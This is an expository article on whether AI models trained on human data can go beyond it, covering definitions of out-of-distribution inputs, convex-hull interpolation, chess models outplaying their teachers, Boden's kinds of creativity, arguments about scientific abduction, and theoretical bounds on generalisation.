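# Whether AI models trained on human data can become different from it, and how one could tell

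## What it would mean for a model to differ from its training data

Most AI models in wide use learn from things that people made. Language models learn from books, web pages and computer code, image models from captioned photographs and drawings, and some game-playing programs from records of human games. Training pushes a model to match this material closely, and researchers disagree about whether the result can be more than a good copy. Some hold that a model can only rearrange what people have already produced, while others point to models that outplay everyone whose games they learned from. Part of the disagreement is over what "different from the training data" means. The phrase has several meanings, and evidence that a model is different in one sense is often no evidence that it is different in another.

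### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units, whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. It reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples in a stage called pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that the human writer used more probable. This reduces the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the training text, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct next token. With unlimited data,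 an ideal network would minimise the cross-entropy by exactly matching how often people continue a given passage in each possible way.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question from a school exam, it may well write the next question instead of answering. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, treats next-token prediction as the single skill that pre-training teaches and the source of all the model's knowledge.

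Post-training is all training after the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, people compare the model's own answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks in mathematics or programming, a program rather than a person checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

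Some of these stages keep a model closer to human sources than others. Pre-training penalises any departure from what people wrote, whereas training with a checking program penalises only wrong results. An attempt unlike any human solution therefore earns the full reward if its answer is correct.

### Inside and outside the data

A model's training examples can be treated as draws from a pattern of probabilities called the training distribution. An input or task is out-of-distribution if it is very unlikely or impossible under that pattern. For a model trained on daylight photographs of cats and dogs, another daylight photograph of a cat is clearly in distribution and a chest X-ray is clearly out, but most cases that matter are less clear.

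A modern model has several training distributions. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign one to each stage of training. They count an input as out-of-distribution for a stage if, for example, its probability there falls below a threshold. A programming request in an odd format may be not unusual for the pre-training text but very unlikely among the fine-tuning examples. If the model fails on this request, it has failed to follow instructions but may still have the relevant knowledge. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and outsiders often cannot estimate the probabilities because many companies do not disclose their training data.

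A stricter definition does not use probabilities. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines the training support as only the token sequences in the pre-training data, and measures how far a new sequence is from them. By that standard, almost every long sentence is outside the data, including most of what people write each day.

Categories that seem natural to a scientist can also be a poor guide to what is new to a model. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 tests in which a model had to predict a property of a kind of material missing from its training data, such as all compounds containing one chemical element. On one large database, the best model scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, in 85% of the tests that left out a single element. The model describes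 elements by attributes such as electronegativity, so its training data can still contain elements similar to the missing one. The researchers also checked where the withheld materials fell in the model's internal map of materials. When they left out magnesium, the training data still covered the regions containing 76% of the magnesium compounds. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside the covered regions, and the predictions for those were nearly worthless.

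### The convex hull

Geometry appears to offer a clearer distinction. Interpolation means estimating between known points and extrapolation means estimating beyond them, and researchers often define "between" precisely using the convex hull. If each training example is a pin in a board, placed according to two measurements such as a dog's height and weight, the convex hull is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched tightly around all the pins, including the edge. A new pin within this area is a case of interpolation, and one outside it is a case of extrapolation. Algebraically, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. This definition works in any number of dimensions, so it also applies to images. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a point with 784 coordinates.

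Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that under this definition, interpolation almost never happens with realistic data. They started from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about *N* points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point from the same ball lands inside the hull of those points tends to 1 if *N* is above 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and to 0 if *N* is below it. As a rough guide, the formula gives a threshold of about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 coordinates each, the threshold is a number with about 460 digits, while the dataset has 50,000 training images.

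When data has many dimensions, even an ordinary test, with new examples from the same source as the training data, requires extrapolation, as the appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. This is because high-dimensional objects have nearly all their volume close to the surface. In a flat disc, 81% of the area lies within nine tenths of the radius. In a ball of 100 dimensions, the share of the volume is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003%. Almost every point is therefore in the outer shell and lies farther out than the others in some direction.

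The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues passed photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures, through a trained image network and kept a random few of its 512 internal coordinates. With 10 coordinates, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 coordinates, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. They concluded that deployed models almost always extrapolate, that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model performs on new data, and that the field needs better definitions of extrapolation.

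This does not prove that models go beyond their data in any interesting sense, because a routine test photograph of a cat lies outside the hull, and so do an X-ray and random static. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 test images all lie outside the hull, though only by 1% to 27% of its diameter. An image can also lie inside the hull and look unlike the training data. The pixel-by-pixel average of a horse photograph and a lorry photograph from the training set is inside the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure.

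Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the argument is based on the wrong dimensions. Suppose that two units in a network respond to the angle of a line, each most strongly to a different angle. As the angle changes, the pair of responses traces a curve. The responses to an angle halfway between two training angles lie on that curve but off the straight segment joining the two training points, so they fall outside the hull even though the angle is between the training angles. Bonnasse-Gahot therefore compressed the 128-unit final layer of several small image classifiers to a few underlying quantities. Eight or even four were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in this compressed space most test images lay inside the hull. With 16 quantities about half did, and in that space distance to the nearest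 training example predicted correct classification more reliably than hull membership.

Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can create a false appearance of interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy partly addresses this concern, but it covers only small networks on simple images. The researchers agree that hull membership is a poor guide to performance. Distance from the training examples is more informative, but it depends on the space in which one measures it. Theorists have also used distances between distributions to bound a model's error on shifted data.

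### Four senses of difference

Besides meeting unfamiliar inputs, a model can itself depart from its origin: in its outputs, its capabilities, its internal representations or its dispositions.

The easiest way for a model to differ from its training data is to produce new outputs. There are more possible chess games than atoms in the universe, and after about the fifteenth move a game almost always differs from every recorded one. A program that only imitates club players will therefore produce games that nobody has played. The philosopher Margaret Boden's kinds of creativity are relevant to the separate question of whether new arrangements of old parts can be new ideas.

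Capability is what a model can achieve, as measured by its success at a task. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1000, a beginner's level, and it played at about 1500. A perfect imitator reproduces the average of its players' move probabilities, and they proved that such an average can never score better than the best player in it. But when a sampling parameter called the temperature is set close to zero, the model always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose that many weak players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make mistakes that differ from player to player. The best move is still the most common choice, so the model plays it every time. This works like a majority vote, and it allowed the model to outperform every player it learned from using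 only moves that those players would have played. It depends on the players making different mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain, which the researchers linked to a lack of diversity in its data.

A model could differ from its training data in its internal representations, the patterns of activity by which it encodes words and concepts. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes an experiment on embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside a model. When given a point between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", several language models treated it as a concept with definite properties, although human language has no word for such a blend. A reader of the models' ordinary prose would never notice this, because ordinary input contains only real tokens.

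After further training, a model's answers can also fail to reflect what its internal states represent. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were by a person or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read the models' internal states, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average, mainly by changing how the models turned their internal states into answers, while the states themselves changed less.

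A model's dispositions are its habits and values, meaning what it tends to do or favour when several responses are possible. A simple example is the habit of answering a question, where a base model might add another question. In a less obvious example, from Laubrock's pilot study, four commercial models judged whether short chat messages were written by a human or an AI. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, although two of the four had written them. Yet the confidence ratings of one of those two, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked the AI message as more likely to be AI in 69% to 90% of AI-human pairs, depending on the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. It could tell the messages apart fairly well but still leaned heavily towards answering "human". Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, calls this ability "sensitivity" and this leaning a "criterion". Two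 judges with equal sensitivity can have very different criteria, so a model may match people in capability but differ from them in disposition.

### What a demonstration needs

To claim that a model has gone beyond its training data, one has to know what that data contained. CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, became known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings as well as in photographs, and many researchers took this as generalisation to unfamiliar styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined 200 million web images of the kind used to train such models and found that at least 16 million were sketches, paintings or similar renditions. Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of the test pictures from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but they had left millions of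 other renditions in place. When the 2024 team trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Much of the apparent generalisation had been due to leakage, which occurs when the training data contains material that a test assumes the model has never seen.

For most leading language models, nobody outside the company can run such a check. Researchers have two main alternatives. Some use open models such as *Olmo 3* (2025), which comes with its training text, including a pre-training mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Others train small models on data they control completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model on machine-written children's stories, which should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, and then added typos as an input that was certain to be new. These setups are less realistic, so a result from a toy model may not carry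 over to a large one.

A claim that a model differs from its training data also needs a measure that suits the kind of difference claimed. Overlap with the training text can show that a sentence is new, but not that a model plays better chess or holds different values. A score on any measure also means little until people have taken the same test. The survey *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 146 papers on language model benchmarks reported a human baseline and 305 did not. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) adds that existing baselines are often not rigorous enough or too poorly documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows how a baseline can change the interpretation of a result. It tested models on six image distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to those trained on web-scale data. Current models had serious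 trouble with the distortions, which might have looked like a failure to generalise if the best models had not matched or beaten the best human observers on the same images.

A random string of letters is new by almost any measure, so a demonstration has to distinguish new ability from error and noise. Zhang and colleagues did this by penalising mistakes. Each of their models played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program whose strength the researchers had calibrated at the chosen settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries. An unusual move raised a model's rating only if it helped the model win. Systematic errors can also be informative. A judge who guesses will, on average, rank human and AI texts at chance level. A bias towards one answer shifts the judgement of all texts equally, so it cannot reverse their order. Some models in Laubrock's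 study reliably ranked the texts in reverse, so they must have detected a real difference between human and AI texts but mistaken which kind it indicated.

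## Arguments over whether new ideas are more than recombination

On a common view, a model's answer contains no new idea if it only rearranges ideas that people already had, even if the answer is correct, useful and absent from the training data. Whether this objection is fair depends on what a new idea could be besides a rearrangement of old ones. Much of the discussion starts from Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity, which differ in how the new idea comes about.

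### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable. An idea may be new in history or new only to the person who has it. She treats newness to the person as the basic case, since any idea that is new in history is also new to the person who first has it.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Boden's example is Macbeth's description of sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve. Sleep and knitting were both commonplace, but the combination was new. The image works because sleep repairs a worried mind roughly as knitting mends cloth.

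Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Mostly unwritten rules determine what belongs to the style, much as grammar determines which strings of words are English sentences. One of her examples is AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that drew and coloured pictures in a style he had programmed. Cohen admitted that he would not have dared to use some of its colour schemes.

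Transformational creativity changes the rules. Under a rule that all organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that rule when he proposed that benzene is a ring, which gave chemists a new class of molecules to study that the rule had excluded.

People who complain that models only recombine usually mean that models lack this third kind of creativity. By Boden's account, most people also lack it most of the time, since even professional artists and scientists spend nearly all their careers exploring. She also thought combination was the hardest kind for a computer. A program can join stored concepts endlessly, but it needs a lot of knowledge about the world to tell which combinations are valuable. No program had that knowledge in 2009, and language models have since acquired much more of it from text.

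### Language models as a cultural technology

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued that a language model is more like a library than a mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing and print, which pass on what people know, and with markets and bureaucracies, which condense it. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, without any buyer needing to know the details. In their view, a language model does something similar for text, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

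On this view, the models lack the ability to find things out. People act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. Technologies for passing on ideas are useful only because somebody has the ideas first, and the four researchers do not think larger models will change this. In *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

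This position allows for more novelty than the comparison with a library suggests. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day innovate, since human brains do. They also think that today's models could reveal patterns across human knowledge that no individual has noticed. Such a pattern could be new to everyone, and they would object only to crediting the model with discovering it.

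Their description fits pre-training best, though they point out that later training also relies on people, thousands of whom rate the model's answers. It fits less well when a program checks the answers, because that training can reward solutions unlike any human one. Whether it adds abilities or only brings out existing ones is an empirical question.

### Recombination and origins in human minds

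Another reply accepts that models recombine and adds that people do too. The blogger Goedecke argues in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* that no one can have an idea entirely independent of what they have read or experienced. He reasons that if recombination rules out new ideas, it rules them out for people too, unless inspiration is supernatural. He therefore rejects the claim that the structure of language models prevents them from having new ideas.

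The comparison leaves out that people can experiment, a difference Goedecke raises later in the essay. In the story, Archimedes found his principle by getting into a bath, where he observed something that was in no book. A model that only reads has to rely on what other people observed and wrote down. This matters much less in mathematics, which doesn't require a laboratory, so Goedecke took the lack of interesting mathematics by models as evidence that something else was missing. That part of his essay is out of date. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, cite a case in which the language model GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics and another version of the model produced a formal proof of it.

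Boden rejects the common argument that a computer cannot be creative because it does only what its program tells it to do. She replies that a computer does what its program enables it to do, which may be more than the programmer could have specified. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play draughts well enough to beat him. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and his program AARON a world-class one. These cases refute the general claim that a made thing cannot surpass its maker, but they don't show that a program can leave behind the style or game its maker gave it.

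Franceschelli and Musolesi think that AI cannot break the rules that existing human ideas follow, at least so far. An AI agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, may write new tools for itself. But they expect it to stay within human limits, because the model that writes the tools is still a probabilistic model of human language. They make an exception for further training that pushes a model away from what people write. Even without such training, the same reasoning would not justify a limit on skill, because the chess model that outplayed all the players it learned from was also a model of human moves. Their claim is about breaking rules, though, and they regard testing for that ability as an open and perhaps unsolvable problem.

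### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot "jump"

A Google DeepMind researcher has given a more detailed argument for a limit. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a current language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity. The title comes from a diagram by Einstein in which the scientist jumps from experience to axioms, the unproved starting assumptions of a theory, and then deduces consequences from them that others can test.

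Zahavy begins with three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a fact. If rain makes streets wet and it rained, the street is wet. Induction infers that rule from many rainy mornings with wet streets. Abduction starts from something surprising, such as a wet street on a dry-looking day, and infers a possible explanation, such as overnight rain. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

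Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both picking a known cause, as when someone infers rain from a wet street, and the much harder task of inventing a new rule, as Einstein did. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a news report on the paper, Zahavy grants that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He also writes that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, requires an abductive leap. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version. The claim that models cannot perform abduction at all is therefore hard to defend, which leaves the narrower claim that they cannot invent the axioms of a new physical theory.

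The next premise is that Einstein had almost no data to generalise from. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight near the Sun, the most famous confirmation of Einstein's theory, only after he had published it.

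Zahavy's own figures suggest that Einstein did not lack data. A body's inertial mass is its resistance to being pushed, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had shown the two to be equal to within about one part in a billion. This agreed with Newton's theory, which allows for the equality but does not explain it. In a passage that Zahavy quotes, Einstein described his breakthrough as giving the equal fall of all bodies a deep meaning. A learner that reacts only to errors would have found none to correct in these data, but a system that looks for unexplained coincidences, or for conflicts between theories, would have had something to work on. Zahavy accepts that an AI could have noticed that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time.

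He anticipates the reply that Einstein was simplifying physics and that a machine could do the same. He argues that the simplicity appeared only at the end, after years of wrong equations, and that a machine searching for simple descriptions might have added Vulcan instead. This is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but many search methods allow worse intermediate results.

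Zahavy argues that axioms cannot come from logic either, because deduction starts from them. This is true within one theory, but an axiom of one theory can be a theorem of another. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports an objection by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as the effect of a particle. Einstein could not have done this because quantum field theory did not yet exist, and Feynman knew what result he was aiming for. Still, the example shows that whether a result needs a jump depends on what one already knows. Zahavy also lists seven principles as Einstein's starting points, but Einstein deduced one of them, that the energy of gravity is itself a source of gravity, from *E* = *mc*² and the equality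 of inertial and gravitational mass.

Zahavy argues that Einstein drew on his physical experience, or at least his memory of it. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a sealed lift accelerating through space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy argues that a language model cannot simulate these situations because it has only the words of physics. He therefore recommends world models, which are learned simulators in which an AI can act and observe the results.

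Balani and Panda answer with the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units, each equal to a constant times the radiation's frequency. They say he was responding to a contradiction in classical theory, which predicted that a hot object would emit infinite energy. Historians of physics usually say instead that Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements, then introduced the units to derive it. On either account, the idea came from mathematics and not from an imagined bodily sensation. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) offers another possible exception, identity abduction, in which a thinker recognises that two separately developed structures are the same because a good representation makes their common form visible. Balani and Panda suggest that Einstein's own principle may be an example, since it treats two kinds of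 mass as one.

Balani and Panda do not think that models can jump either. They propose that a thinker will abandon a theory only once its failure becomes a physical burden on the thinker. They support this with tests of Llama models in which accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while uncertainty about the next token barely changed. This is evidence of poor calibration, but it does not show that better calibration would lead to new theories, which they say they have not tested.

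If Zahavy is right about Einstein, language models lack the means by which one physicist reached one theory. That does not establish his claim, repeated in the abstract of the later conference version, that they are "structurally incapable" of forming new axioms, because a single case cannot show that no other means exist. Zahavy does restrict his proposal to the physical sciences and suggests that mathematics may call for another kind of simulation. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) applies his question to mathematics and finds that none of the three kinds of inference alone explains where new content comes from.

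Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested part of the question experimentally in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. They gave models puzzles with a missing part and a natural way to fill it in. In the simplest puzzle, one item enters a hidden middle stage and one comes out, so the natural guess is that the middle stage holds one item. The researchers then added conditions that rule out this guess. The stage may hold at most three items, and an operation on it must change something, undo itself when repeated and leave the entering item in place. The only solution has three items, two of which swap places.

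On the main set of puzzles, three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions. With the conditions, they gave the correct unnatural answer in 159 of 162 trials. All 14 models together gave the excluded answer once in 13,300 attempts. These models can abandon a default when the conditions rule it out. But the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to find his own. A closer test would be to train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity.

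### Choosing the parts

Anything can be described as a recombination if the parts are small enough. *On the Origin of Species* is an arrangement of letters and punctuation marks that were in use long before Darwin. A language model's output is an arrangement of tokens, and so is anything a person types. At this level, the claim that models only recombine is correct, but it does not distinguish Darwin's writing from a copied timetable.

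The claim that new ideas are just recombination has a definite meaning only if there is a fixed set of parts and fixed rules for joining them. If a songwriter has five chords and writes sequences of four, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences. "She only recombined" then means that her song uses one of the 625, and a sixth chord would prove it false. Few people who make the claim about language models specify the set of parts in this way.

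The choice of parts and rules can also determine whether an idea counts as transformational. Kekulé's ring does if the rule is that carbon atoms form open strings, because it breaks that rule. But if the parts are atoms and the only rules are how many bonds each atom can form, the ring was already a possible arrangement that nobody had explored. Boden admits that she has no sharp line between exploring and transforming. Even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. *The transformational creativity hypothesis* examined whether her scheme could be made exact enough to test and concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague.

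A language model always follows its own procedure for picking tokens, but that procedure is different from the theory a sentence is about. Franceschelli and Musolesi infer that a model cannot break with existing understanding, since it strictly follows the system it has learned. But a model could follow its sampling procedure exactly and still produce a sentence that contradicts a rule of chemistry, just as Kekulé's brain obeyed the same laws of chemistry before and after he thought of the benzene ring. Whether a model produces good sentences of this kind is an empirical question.

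Shi and colleagues avoided much of this vagueness by fixing their list of natural answers before generating any puzzles. Their result is therefore clear, but it applies only to novelty relative to that list, and nobody has such a list for physics or poetry.

### Finding antecedents in hindsight

Even with the parts fixed, a determined reader can usually find forerunners of an idea once it exists. Einstein's work is often treated as the standard for real originality, yet it had forerunners too. Ernst Mach had already questioned the special status of unaccelerated motion. Henri Poincaré had used the same transformed time variable as Einstein, but he called it fictitious, while Einstein took it to be simply time. Marcel Grossmann introduced Einstein to the mathematics of curved spaces. Boden acknowledges in passing that Shakespeare may have taken his image of sleep from an earlier writer such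 as Petrarch.

Hindsight makes these forerunners look more obvious than they were. A reader who knows the finished theory can tell which few papers out of thousands mattered, and which remarks in them. A physicist in 1905 could not know this, and even Poincaré, who knew of the variable, did not draw Einstein's conclusion. Finding the parts of an idea in earlier work therefore does not show that it was easy to put them together.

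Experts who judge a mathematical result by an AI, such as the one on the unit distance problem in geometry, can nearly always connect it with known techniques. A standard that rejected the result for that reason would also reject most human mathematics. A fairer test would also search for forerunners of human results of similar standing, and compare how far each result departs from its nearest one. However, a model's training data may include far more than any judge has read, so a judge can also miss a forerunner in that data and mistake a borrowed idea for a new one.

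### Whether a model's character is its own

There is a similar disagreement over whether a chatbot's apparent character, such as patience or curiosity, is new or one of the many that people have written. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), describe a chatbot as playing a part. Its training text contains an enormous number of real and fictional characters, and it continues a conversation as a character that fits it would. They add that the model need not settle on a single character at the start. In a game of twenty questions, for example, it may say it has thought of an object, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

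In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a version of this view called the persona selection model. In this account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. The account leaves open whether the assistant's character explains all of the model's behaviour. Researchers have also looked for features inside models that correspond to such characters.

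Refinement can change a character as well as select one, though the word "selection" suggests that the character was ready-made. Whether the result is a recombination again depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are single traits, such as patience or dry humour, every possible assistant and every person is a recombination. If they are whole characters from human writing, an assistant that holds thousands of conversations at once and keeps no memory between them has no close counterpart among people, though it may have some in science fiction.

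Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It describes Claude as a new kind of entity that can differ from humans, fictional AIs and earlier AI models, while acknowledging that humans created Claude and that the record of human civilisation shaped it deeply. These statements are compatible, since one concerns what Claude may be and the other where it came from. However, the document is weak evidence that Claude is in fact different. It expresses an aim, and Anthropic uses it in training, so a Claude model that describes itself as a new kind of entity may only be repeating what it learned from the text.

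## What mathematical theory says about learning beyond the data

Machine learning theorists have mostly studied narrower questions with provable answers, such as how many mistakes a model can make on inputs unlike its training data, rather than what counts as a new idea. Each proof relies on assumptions about the data and the learner, so its relevance to language models depends on how well the models and their data meet those assumptions.

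### A bound on errors after the data changes

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on email from thousands of existing users and then installs it for a new user, who receives different email. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly such a filter can do:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½*d* + λ

Here *d* is a distance between the two kinds of data, and λ measures how well a single rule could handle both. The full theorem adds a small term because one has to estimate *d* from a limited sample.

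If the filter misclassifies 5% of the existing users' email, the error on old data is 5%. Any two filters that the training method could have produced will disagree about some share of the old email and some share of the new. The term ½*d* is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. If one pair disagrees about 4% of the old email and 14% of the new, and no pair has a larger difference, ½*d* is 10%. The last term, λ, is the error of the best shared filter on the old email plus its error on the new. If those are 2% and 3%, λ is 5%, and the filter will misclassify at most 5 + 10 + 5 = 20% of the new user's email.

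The proof compares the trained filter with the best shared one. On the old email, the trained filter misclassifies 5% of messages and the shared filter 2%, so they can disagree on at most 7%. On the new email, their disagreement can be at most 10 points higher, or 17%. The shared filter misclassifies 3% of the new email, so the trained filter can misclassify at most 20%.

One can estimate the distance without knowing which new messages are spam, by training a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones. The better it does, the larger the estimated distance. Ben-David and colleagues tried this with classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. Classifiers trained on reviews of products more distant from clothing made more mistakes on clothing reviews. The bound was too loose to be a useful guarantee, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well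 above one half, the error rate of random guessing.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a small distance does not guarantee success either. Suppose the new user receives exactly the same mixture of email as everyone else, 30% of it newsletters, but considers newsletters spam. The distance is zero, yet any filter must be wrong about each newsletter for either the old users or the new one. So λ is at least 30%, and a filter that was perfect for the old users is wrong about 30% of the new user's email. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new situation, which nobody has for an unsolved scientific problem.

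The theorem also sets an upper limit on error. It can guarantee that a classifier will work on some unfamiliar inputs, but a high limit does not prove that the classifier will fail on them.

### How a network continues past its data

How a network behaves far from its training examples depends partly on its design. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied simple networks made of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass the input on unchanged when it is positive. The graph of each unit is two straight pieces joined at a corner, so a network of these units computes a function made of straight or flat pieces. With enough pieces, the function can follow a curve closely wherever the network has training examples.

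Suppose a network learns *y* = *x*² from examples with *x* between −1 and 1, and outside that range continues in a straight line with the slope the curve has at the edge. At *x* = 3 it predicts 5, while the correct answer is 9. Xu and colleagues proved that predictions approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin, for an idealised network with two layers, infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. At ten times the distance from the origin, the slope can differ from its final value by only about a tenth as much. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became almost straight just outside the training range, and a straight-line fit explained more than 99% of their variation.

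These networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extrapolate linear functions indefinitely, as long as the training examples covered every direction. In the idealised case, 2*d* well-chosen examples are enough for a linear function of *d* variables, so 20 examples can determine a function of ten variables everywhere. But if one variable never changes in the training data, the network can go wrong when that variable does change. Xu and colleagues compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

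Changing a network's design can change how it extrapolates. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer version did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. A more practical example is networks that operate on graphs, such as maps of towns and roads. To find the length of the shortest route to a town, one can take the shortest distance to each neighbouring town, add the length of the connecting road, and choose the smallest total. If the network is built to take the minimum, it only has to learn to add, which is a linear operation. With suitable designs and training data, such networks predicted well on maps of sizes and shapes they had not seen.

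The theorem refutes the general argument that a network trained on examples can only interpolate between them, though it does not directly describe language models, which have a different architecture and work with tokens. Many functions fit the examples equally well but differ outside the data, and the network's built-in assumptions determine which of them it follows. These assumptions can be right for some problems but not others.

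### Counting combinations of skills

A different line of theory is about language models themselves and asks whether they can combine skills in ways their training text did not. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. For one family of models with *N* weights and *D* training tokens, the cross-entropy on new text is about

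1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

They interpret the first number as reflecting the freedom people have in choosing their next word, which no model can remove. The rest is excess error, which roughly halves when both *N* and *D* grow tenfold.

Arora and Goyal connect this excess error to understanding with a classic example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has an excess error of log 2 on a question about who "they" are. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's errors on suitable multiple-choice questions like this one closely follow its excess error on ordinary text, and that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, such as resolving pronouns or recognising irony. Under these assumptions, they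 prove that a model's competence at sets of several skills improves almost as fast as its competence at single skills.

Many of those sets were probably new to the model, because there are far more possible sets than training passages. There are about 8.25 × 10¹² ways to choose five skills from 1,000. The pre-training mix of Olmo 3, for comparison, amounts to about 60 billion passages of 100 tokens. If every passage showed a different set of five skills, the passages would cover only 0.7% of the sets. A model that could handle even 10% of all sets must therefore have learned to handle many that it never saw. The same reasoning underlies Skill-Mix, a later test in which a model must write a short passage displaying several randomly chosen skills.

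The numbers depend on how many skills a passage contains. A passage that shows ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 60 billion such passages could in principle cover every set. But the argument still holds if there are more skills to choose from. With 10,000 skills there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets of five, and the same passages would cover at most 0.002% of them. Arora and Goyal have tens of thousands of skills in mind.

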